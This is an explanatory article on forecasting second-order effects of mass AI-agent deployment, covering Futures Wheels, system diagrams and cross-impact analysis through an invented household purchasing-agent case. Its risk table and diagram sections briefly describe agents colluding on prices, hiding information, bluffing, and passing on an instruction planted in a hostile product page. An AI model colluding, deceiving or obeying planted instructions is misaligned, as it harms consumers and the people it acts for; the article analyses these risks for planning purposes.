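# Methods for anticipating second-order consequences of deploying autonomous AI agents at scale

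## Second-order consequences and why many AI agents produce them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as buying goods, writing code or sending messages. First-order consequences are the direct effects of deploying agents on their users and on the tasks they perform. Second-order consequences are the effects that first-order consequences then produce through interaction, adaptation or accumulation. The term also covers third- and later-order effects, because in practice nobody can reliably tell the orders apart. The methods for anticipating these effects come mostly from outside AI, from technology forecasting, industrial management, social science and military planning, and most are decades older than AI agents.

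In an invented example with illustrative numbers, a company is about to release agents that will buy household goods for 10 million households, from retailers that set their prices with agents of their own. Saving each household two hours a month would be a first-order consequence, which the company can measure in a trial with a thousand households. If small shops whose websites the agents read badly lose a third of their sales, and some close, that is a second-order consequence. The trial will not show it, because a thousand households are too few to close a shop or make a retailer change anything.

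### Where the idea comes from

Sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, is the classic statement of the problem. Merton gave five reasons why people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. They may know too little. They may reason badly, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they don't consider later effects. They may hold values that require the action regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction may change what people do, so that the prediction fails. Better analysis helps with ignorance and error, but it helps much less when a company has already announced a launch date. Merton also warned against equating "unanticipated" with "undesirable", since some unanticipated consequences are good.

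*Second-order consequences* (Bauer, Rosenbloom and Sharp, 1969) came out of a NASA-funded project on how the space programme was affecting American society. The book is mostly about how to look for such effects, by drawing analogies with earlier technologies such as the railways and by building up social indicators, which are regular statistics that might show a change in society early.

In the 1970s this sort of work became a profession called technology assessment, the systematic study of a technology's effects on society, especially the unintended, indirect or delayed ones. Its best-known illustration is a chain of consequences that Joseph Coates drew up for television, reproduced in Porter's *Technology Assessment*. People have a new source of entertainment at home, so they go out less. Neighbours therefore meet less, know each other less well, and find it harder to unite over common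 problems. Members of isolated families rely more on each other for their psychological needs, and when spouses cannot meet those needs, some divorce. Coates's chains for the automobile and the refrigerator also end in divorce. Porter calls the exercise "semi-serious", which seems right. If each of the five steps after the first has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole chain is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Plausible chains are easy to write but usually wrong at some link, which is a good reason to want methods that go beyond storytelling.

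Timing is also a problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the dilemma of control. A technology is easy to change early in its life, but nobody yet knows which changes it needs. By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Governments tend to act late. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, observes that legislators and administrators often require evidence of harm before they will act. The purchasing-agent company can alter its agents in an afternoon before release, but not two years later, when retailers have rebuilt their warehouses and websites around them. Collingridge himself doubted that forecasting could solve this problem, and put more faith in choosing technologies that stay easy to correct. His doubt is a serious objection to relying on forecasts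 alone, but a weaker one to forecasting at all, because someone who wants to keep a decision reversible still has to know which parts of it are about to become irreversible.

### Two measured cases

Some of the best measurements so far come from software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. The three generations of tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete tasks alone. With all three in use, commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

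The 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases cover different sets of tools. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate releases for the autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits still rose by 140%, far more than releases did.

Demirer and colleagues put the gap down to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-generated work and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A small calculation gives a feel for that number. Let output depend equally on code C and human effort H (the equal weights are a simplification, not their estimate):

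Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 implies an exponent of −3. If code (C) and human effort (H) both start at 1, and code rises by 180% to 2.8 while human effort stays fixed, output rises by 24%. An unlimited supply of code would raise output by at most 26%.

There is another bottleneck, which may be users. Demirer and colleagues found that four large app marketplaces gained more new applications overall, though the size of the increase varied a lot. They found no rise in total use during the applications' first three months. They cannot tell whether the extra applications are poor or whether people need time to find them. Their data also exclude software that companies build for internal use.

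Something similar appears in science, though the evidence is weaker. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. According to Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 41% of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments. Of those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. These are self-reports from online panels, which may over-represent frequent users of AI.

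The mechanism does not depend on special assumptions, though. A laboratory that has ten ideas a month and tests all ten has no backlog. If AI raises the ideas to fourteen a month and the tests to eleven, 36 untested ideas will have piled up after a year, even though both stages have become faster.

### Feedback, delay, correlation and adaptation

In both cases, the indirect effect comes from interactions between an AI tool and the people around it. When large numbers of agents act for different owners, interactions among the agents also produce indirect effects.

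Some second-order consequences come from feedback loops, in which a change has effects that strengthen or weaken it. Purchasing agents that prefer sellers with many reviews send those sellers more orders, which bring more reviews. This reinforcing loop can turn a small early lead into dominance without any agent making a mistake. In the flash crash of May 2010, automated selling triggered more selling in much the same way. Agents that always buy from the cheapest shop form a balancing loop, since their orders push up its price and they then leave.

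Delay can make a balancing loop swing back and forth. Suppose shop A sells a detergent for 10.00 and shop B for 10.20, and both adjust their prices overnight, up 5% after a day with orders and down 5% after a day without. On Monday every agent buys from A. On Tuesday A charges 10.50 and B 9.69, so every agent buys from B. On Wednesday B charges 10.17 and A 9.98, so every agent buys from A again. The agents of 10 million households switch shops every day, though each does what its household wants. If prices changed with each order, a fraction of the day's purchases would level them and prevent the swing.

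Adaptation is slower and harder to model. Retailers learn what the agents look for and write their product pages to match. Households stop checking receipts because the agent is usually right, so its errors last longer. Measurements from launch week don't capture these effects because nobody has adapted yet.

Correlation is the source that ordinary testing misses most completely, and a calculation shows why. Let 100 agents work for 100 households, and let each make a bad purchase on 5% of days. If the errors are independent, the number of bad purchases on a given day follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.2. The chance that 30 or more agents err on the same day is

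P(X ≥ 30) = Σₖ₌₃₀¹⁰⁰ C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁶

which is well below one in a hundred trillion. Now let all 100 agents run on the same model and err for the same reason, say a style of product page that the model misreads. On 95% of days no agent errs, and on 5% of days all of them do. The mean is still 5, but the chance of 30 or more errors at once is now 5%, or about one day in twenty.

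Testing one agent gives an error rate of 5% whether the agents err independently or all at once. Ten thousand trial purchases would measure that rate to within half a percentage point but wouldn't show which case applies. Mass failures can also happen when agents share only some of their errors. If a common cause makes all of them fail on 1% of days, and they err independently about 4% of the time otherwise, each agent's error rate is still about 5%, and the chance of a mass failure on a given day is 1%. Real agents fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared errors, since experiments on language models have found that their errors overlap. To detect the overlap, a tester has to put many agents in the same situation and count how often they fail together, and the hard part is guessing which situations to try.

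### How groups of agents fail

A mass failure of this kind is an emergent effect, a property of a group of interacting agents that does not show when each agent is tested alone. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) calls such a property an emergent systemic risk when it arises from the structure and dynamics of the interaction and makes the whole system less safe, reliable or accountable. The framework is conceptual, and the paper leaves experimental validation to later work.

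The most thorough catalogue of such effects is the one that Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, compiled. They sort failures by what the agents want and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two self-driving cars both want to avoid a collision, but they have never practised together and choose incompatible manoeuvres.
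- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In a shortage of baby formula, each purchasing agent serves its own household well by ordering three months' supply, and together they empty the shelves.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where they ought to compete. Bisconti and colleagues cite market simulations in which separately trained agents, each well behaved by itself, spontaneously settled on prices above the competitive level.

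Hammond and colleagues then name seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, largely regardless of the agents' incentives. The right-hand column below applies each factor to the invented purchasing agents.

| Risk factor | How it does harm | Purchasing agents (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to miscoordination, deception or conflict | A retailer's agent hides the fact that a better offer starts tomorrow |
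| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links changes the whole group's behaviour | One wrong price in a popular comparison feed misdirects a million orders |
| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour bad behaviour | Households switch to the agent that bluffs best, because it saves them most |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops and unpredictability | Demand swings daily between two shops |
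| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, so both sides lose a good deal | Retailers refuse to hold stock for agents that may cancel |
| Emergent agency | A combination of harmless parts has goals or capabilities that no part has | Agents that pool their orders come to act as a buyers' cartel |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction opens new routes of attack | A hostile product page plants an instruction that one agent passes to the next |

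The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not present the list as complete. It can help someone look for possible problems, but it does not give their probabilities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the catalogue in February 2025, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

One might hope that making every agent well behaved would be enough. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that it would not. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning of whales. Ninety turn back and ten carry on, and the ten come home with full holds. Next time, how many will turn back? If a tenth of the restrained captains change their minds after each trip, fewer than half the fleet will still be turning back after six trips. (That rate is an illustration, and the essay itself gives none.)

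Bariach and Law argue that agents that are each aligned, meaning that they act in accordance with human values, can still form a misaligned population. They also argue that no real environment will contain only aligned agents, so an agent that shows restraint may lose its place. They accept that safer agents probably make the population safer overall. Their case rests on the claim that agents lack the norms, reputations and laws that restrain people, and that claim is open to challenge. A fine larger than the value of the catch would send all hundred boats home, and a marketplace that bans agents for breaking its rules might restrain purchasing agents in the same way. Before release, a company can at least partly examine whether such rules would work with millions of agents.

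Four methods are available for that kind of examination:

- Cross-impact analysis: if one event happens, how much more or less likely does each of the others become?
- System dynamics: how do backlogs, prices and other quantities move over months or years when feedback and delay act on them?
- Agent-based simulation: what do many separate actors produce together when each follows its own rules or makes its own choices?
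- War-gaming: what will people with their own interests do once the agents are out, including people who want to exploit them?

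## Framing the question and listing possible consequences

Cross-impact analysis needs events, system dynamics needs quantities, and simulations and war games need actors. A team identifies these by listing the release's possible consequences, and the quality of the list depends heavily on the question the team starts with. "What will purchasing agents do to society?" is too vague to inform a decision. The team needs to settle six things first, and the table gives the answers for the purchasing-agent case.

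| To settle | Purchasing-agent case (invented, all numbers illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release to all 10 million households on 1 March 2027, release region by region, or wait |
| System boundary | Inside: households, retailers, price-comparison feeds, marketplaces, delivery firms. Outside: foreign shops, wages, the rest of the economy |
| Time horizon | Two years, with checks after one week, six months and one year |
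| Agents and their owners | 10 million purchasing agents, all on one model run by the company, each placing three orders a week; pricing agents at 6,000 retailers, most of them supplied by three vendors |
| Affected groups | Users, the country's other 30 million households, small shops, suppliers, delivery workers |
| Outcomes that would change the decision | An essential product out of stock across a region for three days; small shops' sales down by a fifth; prices up by 2% for households without agents |

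The company needs to compare the release with alternatives, because a consequence counts against the release only if another option would make it milder. If a rival is going to launch similar agents in May, small shops may lose the same sales whatever the company does. The company would still want to know about those losses, but they wouldn't be a reason to wait.

A workable rule for the boundary is to include anyone the agents could harm, whether or not they are a customer, and anyone whose reaction could change what the agents do next. Retailers meet both criteria. Foreign shops might too, so leaving them out is a simplification, and the team should record it so that critics can challenge it.

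Knowing the number of agents helps estimate how much a small trial would miss. If 1% of them choose the same shop on the same day, that shop gets ten orders in a trial with a thousand households and 100,000 after the full release. Ownership determines who can fix a problem. The company can correct its own agents overnight but has no control over the retailers' agents.

The company should fix the thresholds in the last row before it sees any forecasts. Otherwise it will be tempted to set each one just above the forecast.

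### The Futures Wheel

The most widely taught way to list possible consequences is the Futures Wheel, which Jerome Glenn invented in 1971 as an education student. Glenn (2021) describes it in *The Futures Wheel* as structured brainstorming that needs only paper, a pen and "one or more fertile minds". Participants write a change in the middle of the page, its direct consequences in a ring around it, the consequences of those in a second ring, and so on.

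*The Futures Wheel* (Bengston, 2015), a methods note for natural resource managers, gives the fullest instructions. The organisers describe the change and their main assumptions in a page or less. They recruit groups of four to six people who don't all think alike, and use several groups if the results need to be robust. For the purchasing agents, a group might include a shopkeeper, a warehouse manager, a pricing specialist and someone who doesn't intend to use the product.

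In the first round, the facilitator asks, "If this occurs, then what might happen next?" Participants answer in turn. Each answer must follow from the change with no event in between, but it can be unlikely. A narrow change usually yields about five answers, and a broad one yields 15 to 20 or more.

In the second round, the group treats each first-order consequence as something that has already happened and asks the same question about it. Glenn tells the facilitator to have the group forget the item in the middle of the wheel. Bengston insists on finishing each ring before starting the next, because a group that follows one chain outward falls into linear thinking and has poorer ideas. Most groups stop after a third round of the same process, because anything further out is too tenuous. If every question gets five answers, the wheel then holds 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 consequences.

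The European Commission's *Futures Wheel* worksheet allows five to ten minutes per ring for ideas and another twenty for making sure everyone understands them. *The Future Ripples Method* (Epp et al., 2022) describes a half-day version for innovation teams.

One branch of the purchasing-agent wheel might go like this:

- Centre: from March 2027, 10 million households buy household goods through agents.
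- First round: the agents avoid shops whose web pages they cannot read reliably, so many small shops lose orders.
- Second round: some of those shops start selling through a large marketplace, whose pages the agents read well.
- Third round: the marketplace raises its commission from 8% to 12%, because the shops now depend on it.

The other answers in the third round could include a benefit (small shops reach customers in distant towns) and a new danger (one fault at the marketplace takes thousands of shops offline). There is also a loop. As more shops join the marketplace, the agents find more of the products they search for there and send it more orders, which draws in more shops. Glenn gives the example of highways, where more highways produce more drivers, more congestion and then still more highways. Loops like these are worth marking on the page because they will later go into a system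 dynamics model.

Without prompts, people list consequences in the field they know. Glenn found that economists would focus on economic effects, so he devised a second version of the wheel in which the group must consider a preset list of domains. The European Commission's worksheet uses five domains: social, technological, economic, environmental and political. For AI agents, the seven risk factors from Hammond and colleagues are good additional prompts.

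Glenn acknowledges that the wheel is no better than its participants' judgement, that they may mistake correlation for causation, and that the wheel doesn't show how likely each consequence is or when it would occur.

### Giving a consequence a mechanism, a measure and a date

"Marketplaces gain power over small shops" may be true, but it is too vague to disprove. In its *Introduction to the Futures Wheel*, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) advises groups to avoid words such as "affects", "changes" and "impacts", and to write down what changes, how, and for whom. Vague entries are especially harmful in a futures wheel because the entries in the next ring are based on them and end up even vaguer.

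For a release decision, each consequence that survives the first sorting should also have a measure and a date. The marketplace item could become:

> Purchasing agents read marketplace pages more reliably than small shops' own pages. As a result, shops with fewer than ten staff will make at least 40% of their online sales through marketplaces by 1 March 2028, up from 25% today, as measured by the trade association's quarterly survey.

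The mechanism is the most useful part because the company can test it now, by having its agents read 500 product pages from small shops and 500 from marketplaces. If the error rates are the same, the mechanism doesn't explain the first consequence on the branch, and that consequence and the later ones that depend on it need a different cause.

The measure also needs a comparison. Marketplaces may have been gaining five percentage points a year before anyone had a purchasing agent, in which case a rise from 25% to 30% would not show that the agents had any effect. Apart from any benefit as a precaution, releasing the agent region by region would let the company compare early regions with late ones.

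Doing this for all 155 entries would waste time. About twenty is realistic, and the rest can stay as short phrases until something makes them interesting.

### Language models as participants

Language models can easily fill in a wheel, and Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, tested how well they do it. The test covered four AI uses at different stages of development: a chatbot companion already on the market; a soft toy, in beta release, that answers children's science questions; a "griefbot", in small trials, that imitates a dead relative; and an app, still only a concept, that would match people seeking an assisted death with providers.

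Six language-model agents worked through three rounds for each use, without seeing one another's answers. All six ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and each had a different attitude to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". The agents then sorted their final consequences into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicate risks. The researchers repeated the process 30 times per use. The average number of consequences ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot. Sorting and merging reduced these to 27 and 47 distinct risks, respectively. Few new items appeared after about 20 runs.

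For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in wheels online, each working alone. Eighteen people in each group could ask an AI for suggestions. The experts without AI help came up with 7 to 17 distinct risks per use, and those with it came up with 23 to 32. The laypeople without it came up with 14 to 20.

Another 290 domain experts then rated the risks without knowing where they came from; 170 rated the agents' risks and 120 rated the people's. They judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic, meaning roughly that the effects could spread widely through markets or society. For people working without AI, the share ranged from 12% on the experts' list for the griefbot to 100% on the experts' list for the assisted-death app, the only list to reach 100%. For people with AI help, it ranged from 24% to 63%. The people's risks scored higher than the agents' for likelihood and severity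 but lower for novelty.

That comparison is somewhat biased in the agents' favor. Their instructions for the third round defined a systemic consequence, and the raters used a definition of systemic risk, so part of the 93% reflects only that the agents followed instructions. Thirty runs of six agents also produced 180 wheels per use, whereas only 84 people took part in all. The people worked alone, although the Futures Wheel is normally a group exercise in which participants build on each other's ideas.

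The difference in content is more informative than the scores. The agents wrote about institutional problems, such as overloaded courts and fragmented regulation. Laypeople wrote about effects on individuals, such as losing a job or no longer being able to tell what is real. In long interviews about the three less mature uses, seven specialists added 19 risks the agents had missed. One asked what happens if a child tells the toy about abuse and no school or police officer finds out. The specialists also raised children's grief when a manufacturer discontinues a toy they are attached to, and electronic waste. The agents had listed almost nothing about the environment, and two other models the researchers tried, including the larger GPT-5, had the same gap.

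The specialists also threw risks out, for five reasons:

- The risk applied to any AI product. Data breaches are an example.
- The product could not plausibly cause it. One specialist doubted that anyone could trace "a collapse of social cohesion" to griefbots.
- The wording was too vague to mean anything in particular.
- The harm stayed with individuals or families and did not spread.
- It looked more like a benefit.

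These criteria are a good filter for any list of consequences, except that harms to individuals should be moved to a separate list rather than discarded. Such harms may not be systemic, but they can still be serious enough to stop a release.

The ratings don't show whether a risk will come true. Raters gave the toy's risks the highest average likelihood of the four uses, 3.84 on a five-point scale. One of those risks was "Trust in educational institutions collapses widely", which a talking soft toy seems unlikely to cause. The raters may have judged whether the event sounded plausible in the coming years rather than whether the toy would cause it. Only a follow-up some years from now could show how many of the risks were real, and it can't yet begin for the assisted-death app, which is not in use.

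Fröhling and colleagues conclude that agents should supply breadth and people judgement, and the evidence supports this. The specialists liked having a list to react to instead of starting from nothing, but the researchers warn that ready-made suggestions may narrow what people think of for themselves. It therefore seems best to let people fill in their own wheels first and then show them the agents' list. The same caution applies to simulated experts that supply judgements for a cross-impact matrix.

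### Drawing the whole system

A futures wheel has one thing at its center, usually the product, but effects among many agents often begin between two parties that have no dealings with the product's maker. A diagram of the whole system is a better way to find those effects.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, offer a notation called Agentology for such drawings, with two kinds of diagram. A structure diagram shows who is in the system, with different symbols for software that follows fixed rules, AI agents whose behaviour is probabilistic, and people. Different lines show whether one party informs another, the two communicate, or they coordinate through a change in their surroundings, as drivers do at a traffic light. A process diagram shows the order of events, with solid arrows from one stage to the next and dashed arrows for feedback. Emergent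 effects appear on a higher level than the individual actions that produce them.

In their example of herding in an electricity market, a favourable forecast leads some trading agents to buy, which raises the price a little. Trend-following agents then buy too. The trade press reports the rising price, and the first agents treat the report as more good news. A dashed arrow in the diagram from the press back to the traders completes this reinforcing loop. An analyst who drew only one firm's trading agent would have no reason to include the press.

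In the purchasing-agent case, a structure diagram would have a line between the pricing agents of competing retailers, because they read each other's prices. That line doesn't involve the company's own agents. Collusion can begin between the pricing agents without any agreement. Darius and colleagues describe how one agent raises its price, a competitor's agent follows, and both learn that this is profitable. They also describe a version in which competitors use pricing software from the same vendor. The diagram would show shared vendors too, since three vendors supply most of the retailers.

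The release could make this worse, as a hypothetical example shows. Two retailers each sell 1,000 bottles of detergent a day at 10.00. A bottle costs them 8.00, so each earns 2,000 a day. If one cuts its price to 9.50 and takes all 2,000 sales, it earns 3,000 a day until the other matches the cut, after which each earns 1,500. If the competitor takes a week to respond, the cut brings in an extra 7,000 before it starts to cost 500 a day. If the competitor's pricing agent responds in an hour, the cut brings in an extra 42, which two more hours at the lower price wipe out, so retailers that can match each other this quickly have little reason to cut prices.

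A product that finds each household the lowest price might raise that price, because customers who compare every price every minute give retailers a strong reason to install fast pricing agents. A group that started from the product would probably have listed only "households pay less."

Darius and colleagues acknowledge that Agentology has "a syntax but not semantics". Its symbols have agreed shapes, but there are no rules for working out from a diagram what the system will do. A dashed arrow shows that feedback is possible, not that it is strong enough to matter, and they note that feedback alone does not guarantee an emergent effect. Their electricity and welfare scenarios are also constructed, though they draw on real cases. The diagrams help identify possible consequences, but testing them requires the models in later sections.

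A team can draw the system on a whiteboard in an hour without learning the official symbols. The team then asks the futures wheel question about every arrow, looks for chains of arrows that lead back to where they started, and circles any supplier that several parties share.

### Signs of a bad list

If nearly every entry has the company, its users or its regulator as the subject, the team has limited its analysis to the company and those who deal with it directly. The team can check for this by counting the entries in which two outsiders, such as a retailer and a supplier, act on each other. If there are none, the team can use the structure diagram to find some.

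A list can also stop too early. If a trial with a thousand households could reveal every entry within three months, the team has listed little beyond first-order consequences. People seem to stop there unless something pushes them further, since most of the unaided wheels had a low share of systemic consequences. The usual fix is to return to the sparse outer rings and ask what each group will have learned to do differently after a year.

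Duplicates are hard to spot when they are worded differently. The published list of 21 risks for the chatbot companion had already been through automatic merging, yet three entries still describe a growing burden on healthcare systems. The causes given are a rise in mental health emergencies, widespread mental health decline, and deteriorating physical and mental health. A reader who counts entries will think the list is broader than it is.

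A list with no positive consequences is also suspect, because real changes are rarely so one-sided. In a pilot, before Fröhling and colleagues gave their agents different attitudes, over 90% of the final consequences were risks. UNDP asks for at least one positive and one negative implication in every layer, which can feel artificial but makes people look for both.

Leaving out offsetting reactions is a separate mistake, and probably a more serious one. People who stand to lose from a change usually do something about it. Small shops might share the cost of a product feed that the agents can read, and a competition authority might cap the marketplace's commission. For each serious harm, the team should ask who would want to prevent it and how quickly they could act. If the list omits these reactions, every reinforcing loop in it will appear to continue indefinitely.

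### Merging and ranking

The team should merge entries that have the same outcome but record every route that led to it. "Small shops close" might follow from lost orders, from higher marketplace commissions or from suppliers that stop making small deliveries. UNDP treats such repetition as a possible sign of a systemic problem, which is reasonable here because blocking one route would leave the other two open. Repetition across 30 runs of the same language model is much weaker evidence, because the runs are far from independent.

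A futures wheel can include contradictory consequences. Glenn describes one for the US National Security Agency that listed both "more control" and "less control", and the contradiction revealed a real choice for the agency's managers.

Groups tend to drop rare and severe consequences when they rank their lists. Peter Wagschal, an early user of the futures wheel, proposed recording a consequence only if everyone finds it plausible. This rule keeps out nonsense, but it also lets one unimaginative person block a consequence that everyone else finds plausible. The European Commission's worksheet saves time by having the group pick the most interesting items, which carries a milder version of the same risk.

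A small US Forest Service exercise shows a better way. In *Using the Implications Wheel in Horizon Scanning*, Bengston, DeVaney and colleagues explored what might follow from Americans' growing apathy towards the environment. The seven authors were the only participants. They proposed 32 first-order consequences, kept five, and built those up to 155 entries in all. They scored each entry for desirability, from −5 to +5, and likelihood, from 1 to 9. Although the subject was gloomy, 67 of the 155 entries had positive desirability scores. Another 27 were "likely strong negatives", with a likelihood of at least 7 and a desirability of −4 or −5.

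The scoring also had a special category. Participants could mark an entry as a "catastrophe", which gave it −50 however unlikely it was. Two entries received that mark, and both grew out of the same first-order consequence, the spread of apathy to Europe and the rest of the Americas. That consequence had itself scored only 4 for likelihood. Had the group kept only likely strong negatives after the first ring, it would have cut off the branch that led to both catastrophes, along with three likely strong negatives further out. So it is safer to rank only when the wheel is complete. (The cut from 32 to five came before any scoring, and nobody knows what grew on the other 27 branches.)

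Averages hide severe items too. Suppose seven people score the entry "agents empty the shelves of baby formula across a region". Six expect a brief nuisance and give it −2. The seventh, who has managed a warehouse through a shortage, gives it −5. The average is −2.4, so the entry looks minor. If the seventh person can mark it as a catastrophe, scored as −50, the average is −8.9, which is beyond the end of the ordinary scale, and somebody will ask why. Multiplying likelihood by severity doesn't solve the problem, because the scores are only rankings, and a likelihood score of 8 doesn't mean four times as probable as a 2.

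The simplest safeguard is to keep two lists. The first ranks the entries that the group considers likely and important. The second is unranked and holds every entry that any participant has marked as catastrophic. The group cannot remove an entry from the second list by vote, only by showing that its mechanism cannot work. For the baby formula, the company might limit each household to two weeks' supply per order, then test whether its agents can be made to break the limit.

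## Cross-impact analysis: how one event changes the chance of another

Cross-impact analysis estimates how likely events are and how each one affects the others. A futures wheel shows which consequence might lead to which, but it gives no probabilities and rarely connects one branch to another. In a cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how likely each event is, and then how likely it would become if each of the others happened in turn. These judgements go into a table called a cross-impact matrix, and a computer calculates what they imply together.

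The forecasters Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966 and first applied it in a card game called *Future*. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) reports that Kaiser Aluminum gave away many thousands of copies. Each card described an event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to see whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how the event changed the chances of others. Players could also invest in an event they wanted, which made the game a crude test of policy. In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, programmed the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, so that a computer could run it repeatedly.

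### The procedure

Gordon's 1994 manual sets out these steps:

1. Choose the events, usually between 10 and 40. They come from the list of consequences, and each must be something that either happens by a given date or doesn't. An event left out at this stage can have no influence on the results.
2. Estimate each event's initial probability. Experts can judge each event as if none of the others had happened, or they can allow for the others from the start. Gordon calls the second approach more elegant, and the rest of this section uses it.
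3. For every pair of events, ask: "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?"
4. Check that the answers are compatible with the initial probabilities.
5. Let the computer decide the events one at a time by random draws, adjusting the remaining probabilities after each, and repeat this many times.
6. Change a probability, or add an event, to represent a policy, and run everything again.

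In the purchasing-agent case (all numbers are invented), event A is that most retailers come to use the same pricing model within two years, and event B is that prices stay above competitive levels. The experts give A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.3. When asked how likely B would be if A happened, one expert says 0.7.

That answer is impossible. In 100 imagined futures, A happens in 60 and B in 30. Even if all 30 futures with high prices were among the 60 with a shared pricing model, B would happen in only half of the 60. The general limits are

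(P(B) − 1 + P(A)) / P(A) ≤ P(B | A) ≤ P(B) / P(A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given A. Here the upper limit is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The lower limit comes out negative, so in practice it is zero. The expert can lower the 0.7 or decide that 0.3 was too low for B in the first place. Gordon counts what people learn from such corrections among the main benefits of the exercise.

Suppose the experts settle on 0.45. The probability of B without A then follows, because the two cases together have to give 0.3:

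0.3 = 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × P(B | not A), so P(B | not A) = 0.075

A third event, C, is that the competition authority opens an investigation into retail prices. Its initial probability is 0.25, which rises to 0.6 if prices stay high. By the same arithmetic, it falls to 0.1 if they don't.

The computer works with odds, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The initial odds of B are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, and they become 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 if A happens, so A multiplies the odds of B by 1.91. If A doesn't happen, the multiplier is 0.19. One random play might go like this:

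- The computer draws 0.41 for A. That is below 0.6, so A happens, and the probability of B rises to 0.45.
- It draws 0.52 for B, so prices don't stay high, and the probability of C falls to 0.1.
- It draws 0.07 for C, so the authority investigates anyway.

This future includes an investigation into prices that turn out to be competitive, which is odd but possible. After 10,000 plays, each event's new probability is the share of plays in which it happened. The sampling error is about half a percentage point for an event like B.

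Using odds ensures that no multiplier can push a probability above 1. But when several events affect the same one, the computer multiplies all their ratios together. If two events each triple the odds of a third that starts at a probability of 0.5, the third ends up at 0.9. That is too high if both work through the same mechanism. The result can also be too low. A stoppage at a formula factory or a rush of orders from purchasing agents might do no harm alone while the warehouses are full, but both in the same week could empty the shelves. A table of pairs can't record that combined effect. Gordon acknowledges that real interactions may involve three or more events, and that asking about all of them would take far more work.

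Cross-impact analysis requires a conditional judgement for each ordered pair of events, so 10 events need 90 judgements and 40 events need 1,560. Gordon warns that people asked to make that many are likely to tire before they finish.

### What a policy test assumes

Now suppose the purchasing-agent company limits the share of its orders that can go to customers of any one pricing vendor. This gives retailers a reason to use different vendors, and the experts think it would cut the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.3. The new probability of B is

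0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.075 = 0.1875

The probability of an investigation also falls, from 0.25 to about 0.19, although nobody estimated how the pricing model affects investigations. The effect passes through B, and cross-impact analysis is used to trace such indirect effects.

However, the calculation assumes that 0.45 and 0.075, which describe how often high prices go with a shared model, also describe what would happen if someone changed the model. This causal assumption can fail if a third factor causes both the shared model and the high prices. In a market dominated by a few large chains, the chains might all buy the same software and also keep prices high, with or without it. If that explained the whole association, the company's limit would leave B at 0.3. The calculation also assumes that the measure affects B only through A, but a limit on orders might stop agents from buying at the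 cheapest shop, which would weaken competition and push prices up.

In a sensitivity test, the team changes one judgement and reruns the matrix to see how much the result depends on it. If the probability of B given A is 0.35 instead of 0.45, the probability of B without A is 0.225, and the measure reduces the overall probability of B only to 0.2625. This change of 0.1 removes two-thirds of the measure's benefit, so the company should spend more time on this judgement than on most of the others, perhaps by looking at markets where retailers already share a pricing model.

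The order of events also matters, as the manual's example of five events in the chemical industry shows. The experts judged that more government intervention in innovation would raise the chance of declining returns on conventional research from 0.20 to 0.40. But when the manual makes intervention certain and reruns the matrix, the chance is only 0.29. The likely reason is that the computer processes events in random order. In half of the plays it processes declining returns before intervention, so the impact comes too late to count. This would put the result near 0.30, halfway between 0.20 and 0.40, and all eight results in the manual's two tests lie within 0.01 of such a halfway point.

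So a random order removes about half of each direct impact. In the purchasing-agent case, with only A and B, the probability of B after the measure would be about 0.24 instead of 0.1875. Deciding events in the order they could happen fixes this. Here, the pricing model comes first, then prices, then the investigation. This also halves the number of questions, since experts judge only the effect of earlier events on later ones.

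### Contradictions inside the table

A more serious problem appears in another of Gordon's examples, a matrix of four unnamed events. It gives two ways to calculate the chance that two events both happen, since the calculation can start with either event and multiply its initial probability by the probability of the other given that it happens.

| Pair of events | Starting from the first | Starting from the second |
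|---|---|---|
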